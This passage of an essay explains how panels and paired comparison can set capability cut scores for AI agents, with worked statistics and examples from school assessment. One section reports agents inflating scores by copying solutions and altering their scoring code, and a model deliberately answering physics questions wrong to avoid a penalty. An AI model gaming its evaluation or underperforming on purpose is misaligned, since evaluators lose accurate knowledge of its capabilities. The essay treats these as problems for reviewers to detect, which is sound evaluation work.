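Here a and b are the positions of the two outputs. If they are equal, each output has an even chance of winning. An output one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units higher wins 88%. Elo ratings work the same way on a different scale, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 of these units. Mazeika and colleagues put their AI agents on an Elo scale and fixed the human freelancers at 1,000. This gives readers a human reference point, but a panel would still have to decide which work met a capability threshold.

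Unlike milestones, paired comparison captures whether the parts of a report fit together, but it takes much more expert time. *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* (2022) cites a recommendation of about ten comparisons per piece. For 24 outputs, that means 120 comparisons of two outputs each, or 240 readings. Keeping one output on the screen for four comparisons in a row cuts this to 150 readings, or about 500 hours per task. Consecutive verdicts are no longer independent, though the specialist who proposed the arrangement reported no evidence of bias from it. AQA, the English exam board, calls the method impractical for large-scale marking in *Comparative Judgement*. A study of 24 outputs is much smaller than a national examination, but each output is much longer than an essay.

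Paired comparison also risks circularity if the same people compare and classify the outputs, because their tastes shape both sets of judgments. The curve will then be steep and the standard error small, even if they all overvalue polished charts. A separate group should therefore make the comparisons, and the organisers should also count milestones. If the comparison and milestone scales order the outputs similarly, the cheaper one can replace the other later. If they don't, someone should read the outputs on which they differ most.

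### The Australian writing study

Humphry, Adie and colleagues (2023), in *Using pairwise comparison and ordered exemplars as a basis*, tried both stages on stories by Australian pupils. Teachers first compared pairs of stories and chose the one with more advanced writing. Including earlier judgments, the researchers had 6,541 comparisons of 324 stories, or about 40 per story. They removed one of the 54 judges, whose choices fitted the overall ranking poorly, and the separation index rose from 0.951 to 0.962. This index measures how reliably the scale tells stories apart and has a maximum of 1.

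The researchers then picked eight stories for each of Years 4, 6 and 8, spaced evenly along the comparison scale, and had subject experts check the order. In the second stage, 28 teachers saw the eight stories in order and chose the point on the scale that best represented each grade from A to E. The table shows their average choices, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Grade | Year 4 (11 teachers) | Year 6 (9 teachers) | Year 8 (10 teachers) |
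|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.07 (0.67) | 6.60 (0.81) | 8.01 (0.50) |
| B | 3.88 (1.13) | 4.63 (0.56) | 5.53 (1.03) |
| C | 0.52 (1.79) | 1.89 (1.33) | 2.72 (1.19) |
| D | −2.63 (1.31) | −1.37 (2.10) | 0.64 (1.17) |
| E | −4.55 (0.92) | −4.40 (1.91) | −2.25 (1.18) |

The teachers agreed fairly well about A and much less about some of the lower grades. The standard error of the average is 0.16 for a Year 8 A, but 0.70 for a Year 6 D (2.10 divided by the square root of 9). So a scale can order stories very reliably while teachers disagree about where a grade lies on it.

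Three features of the study would need changing for AI agents. Teachers chose the point that best represented each grade, which is the middle of the grade rather than its lower edge, so the figures in the table aren't cut scores. Of the 28 teachers in the second stage, 25 had also made comparisons in the first, a circularity that separate groups would avoid. The researchers dropped a Year 6 teacher whose choices averaged 68 points below the others' on a display running from 200 to 380. That teacher may have misunderstood the task, but removing judges for being lenient makes the standard error look smaller than it is.

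### A worked example

Suppose 12 judges all read the same five outputs, which reached between 16 and 32 of 40 milestones.

| Milestones | Judges who say "at threshold" | Share | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 9% |
| 20 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 24% |
| 24 | 6 of 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 28 | 9 of 12 | 75% | 76% |
| 32 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 91% |

The fitted curve has an intercept of −6.97 and a slope of 0.29, so the cut score is 24. Four more milestones roughly triple the odds that a judge will say "at threshold".

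The fit gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. Like the pooled figure in Massachusetts, this is naive because the 60 votes come from only 12 people and five outputs. If better presentation had won the 28-point output 11 votes instead of 9, the cut score would have fallen to 23.3.

If the second panel sets its cut score at 27, the average is 25.5. Brennan (2002), in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations*, proves that the standard error of an average of two results is half the difference between them, which here is 1.5. If the naive figure were right for both panels, the standard error of the average would be only 0.8.

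Even 1.5 is an imprecise estimate. The range between the two panels' results, here 24 to 27, is a 50% confidence interval for the long-run average, though Brennan describes it as a 68% interval. Each panel's result is as likely to fall above that average as below it, so the two fall on opposite sides of it only half the time. A 95% interval would run from about 6 to 45 on a scale that stops at 40. Dividing the 24 judges into four panels of six would give a better estimate of how much panels differ, without any extra reading.

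An AI system then attempts the task twice and scores 22 and 26. Its average is 24, which is 1.5 points below the cut score, with a standard error of 2 by the same rule. Combining this with the panels' standard error of 1.5 gives 2.5 (the square root of 2² + 1.5²). If the organisers classify a system only when the gap is more than two standard errors, it would need an average above 30.5 to count as at the threshold or below 20.5 to count as below it, so at 24 the result is undetermined. More runs would reduce the system's standard error but not the panels'.

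The organisers should write this rule down before anyone sees a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives sample wording in which a developer registers beforehand that a score below 60% is strong evidence against a capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and calls for further testing. The rule should also cover undetermined results. If the threshold triggers safeguards, a cautious policy would apply them until the result is settled. If a developer is claiming an achievement, the claim remains unproven.

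### When no output reaches the threshold

If every AI output falls short of the threshold, the curve never reaches 50% within the range that judges saw, and any cut score set beyond that range is a guess.

People can supply the missing work, either on their own or by correcting an agent's output. But if all the work at the threshold comes from people and all the work below it comes from AI systems, judges could sort by style. Including students' work and partly corrected AI outputs reduces this risk. If no person can do what the threshold describes either, there is no work at that level to show the panel, and the study can report only that every output fell below the description.

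### Uneven work and long transcripts

An agent may write excellent code and then draw a conclusion that its own results contradict. The organisers can state in the level description which faults are decisive, and can calculate the cut score with and without the most uneven outputs. Some faults should be kept out of the score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project are both recorded as failures, though the risks are very different. A separate yes-or-no check for destructive actions would deal with this better than a lower score.

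Reviewers read the transcripts because they are too long for every judge to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full, only the start and end of others, and a few messages on either side of an important event. For automated searches, it recommends splitting long transcripts into parts and making the model cite the passage behind each claim, because models sometimes report content that isn't there. People who check the results shouldn't see the model's labels first.

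Critics object that such searches use one unreliable AI system to check another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is a good defence of searching for cheating, but a weaker defence of having a model decide whether a whole run amounts to three days of competent research, so the panel makes that decision.

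### Agents that cheat or hold back

Agents have inflated their scores by copying solutions from a project's version history and altering the code that scores them. Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty.

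A deliberately weak report is still a usable sample of weak work, so it does not harm the cut score, but it makes the system look less capable than it is. Cheating harms both the cut score and the capability determination if it earns milestones for work the agent never did, because judges will then reject an output with a high score and the curve will flatten.

Reviewers should therefore examine every run that counts towards a determination. If they find a fault, the organisers should fix it and repeat the run. Dubois and colleagues list warning signs, such as a success in suspiciously few steps or a system that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. They also describe a test in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. No review can prove that a system tried its best, so it is safest to read a low score as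 a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

### Finding enough judges

Few people can judge three days of specialist research, and many of them work for AI developers. Paired comparison may widen the pool of judges. Raikes, Scorey and Shiell, in *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges*, had four groups compare examination scripts: members of the committee that set the grades, other examiners, teachers and university lecturers. The four groups' judgments placed each grade boundary within a range of 3 marks. All four groups knew the subject, though, so the finding supports using researchers from neighbouring fields more than using the general public.

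AI models could do some of the comparing. In a check for *Joules-to-GDP*, three models judged the same pairs of work, with no label showing which was the AI system's, and any two of them agreed 72% to 77% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement with experts. Models could rank the clearly weak and clearly strong outputs and leave those near the cut score to specialists, provided that specialists also recheck a random sample of the models' choices.

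### New systems and new tasks

Within months, new systems may outperform everything the panel saw. The old outputs remain valid samples, but they may all fall at the bottom of the range. *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* shows how to extend a scale without starting again. It joined a scale for primary pupils' essays to one for secondary pupils' essays by having four experienced judges compare each of the 82 best primary essays with each of the 32 weakest secondary ones.

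In a simulation, pairing essays at random wasted 32.5% of the comparisons between groups, because they involved secondary essays that won or lost every time. An essay that always wins must be better than its rivals, but the model can't estimate by how much. In the real linking, two separate estimates of the 32 essays' positions had a correlation of 0.75, and the researchers would have preferred more than 0.8. For a capability determination, an exact position may not matter, because a new system's work is above the cut score if it consistently beats outputs that are well above it.

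The threshold can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it, because better tools may let a skilled researcher do twice as much in three days. The level description should therefore name the tools the researcher may use, and any revision should have a new version number and apply only to later tests.

Moving a cut score to new tasks is harder. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient* (Benton, 2025) used data from English examinations in which judges compared scripts from 2019 and 2020 to carry grade boundaries from one year to the next. For A-level psychology, which is marked out of 300, judgments on paper 2 alone put the grade A boundary at 186, those on paper 3 alone at 206, and those on all three papers together at 197. The boundaries differed even though pupils' marks on the papers were correlated at 0.66 to 0.78. Only 70 candidates sat the 2020 papers,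 after the pandemic had disrupted teaching, so ordinary years may show smaller differences.

On a scale of 40 milestones, the same difference would be 2.7 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two invented panels. Benton recommends a separate exercise for every exam paper. Across the three subjects he studied, using all the papers narrowed the typical margin of error from 7 marks to 4.5. An AI study should also set a cut score on each of its four tasks and report how far they differ. When a new task replaces an old one, judges can compare outputs from both, allowing for any difference in difficulty, but the new cut score needs its own margin of error.

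### Where the design fits

The design works well for checking a developer's claim that a system has reached a described level, because the developer has already stated the claim, there is time to recruit judges, and outsiders can choose the tasks. OpenAI's research intern is a good candidate because its definition concerns pieces of work that a panel could read.

A body-of-work study could also set the pass mark for an automatic score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical AI models, shows why this would help. Physicians answered 285 cases, and other physicians scored the answers against the checklists used for the models. The average score, rounded to 10, became the pass mark. This ties the pass mark to human work, and *ClinConsensus* cautions that it isn't a universal safety threshold. But the average physician isn't a borderline one, and if the scores are spread evenly around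 the average, about half of the physicians' own answers would fail. A panel could instead classify the answers and find the lowest score that still counts as acceptable. Developers could then apply that cut score to each new model with little extra work, and reconvene a small panel from time to time to check that the score still tracks the quality of the work.

The design is a poor fit for urgent decisions, since recruiting and training two panels takes longer than a release schedule usually allows. It can't test a threshold such as Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, because no single output shows how fast a whole company's research is progressing. For dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, producing and circulating successful work samples may be too risky. The design is also more work than needed to rank systems that are all well above or well below the threshold, since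 paired comparisons alone are enough.
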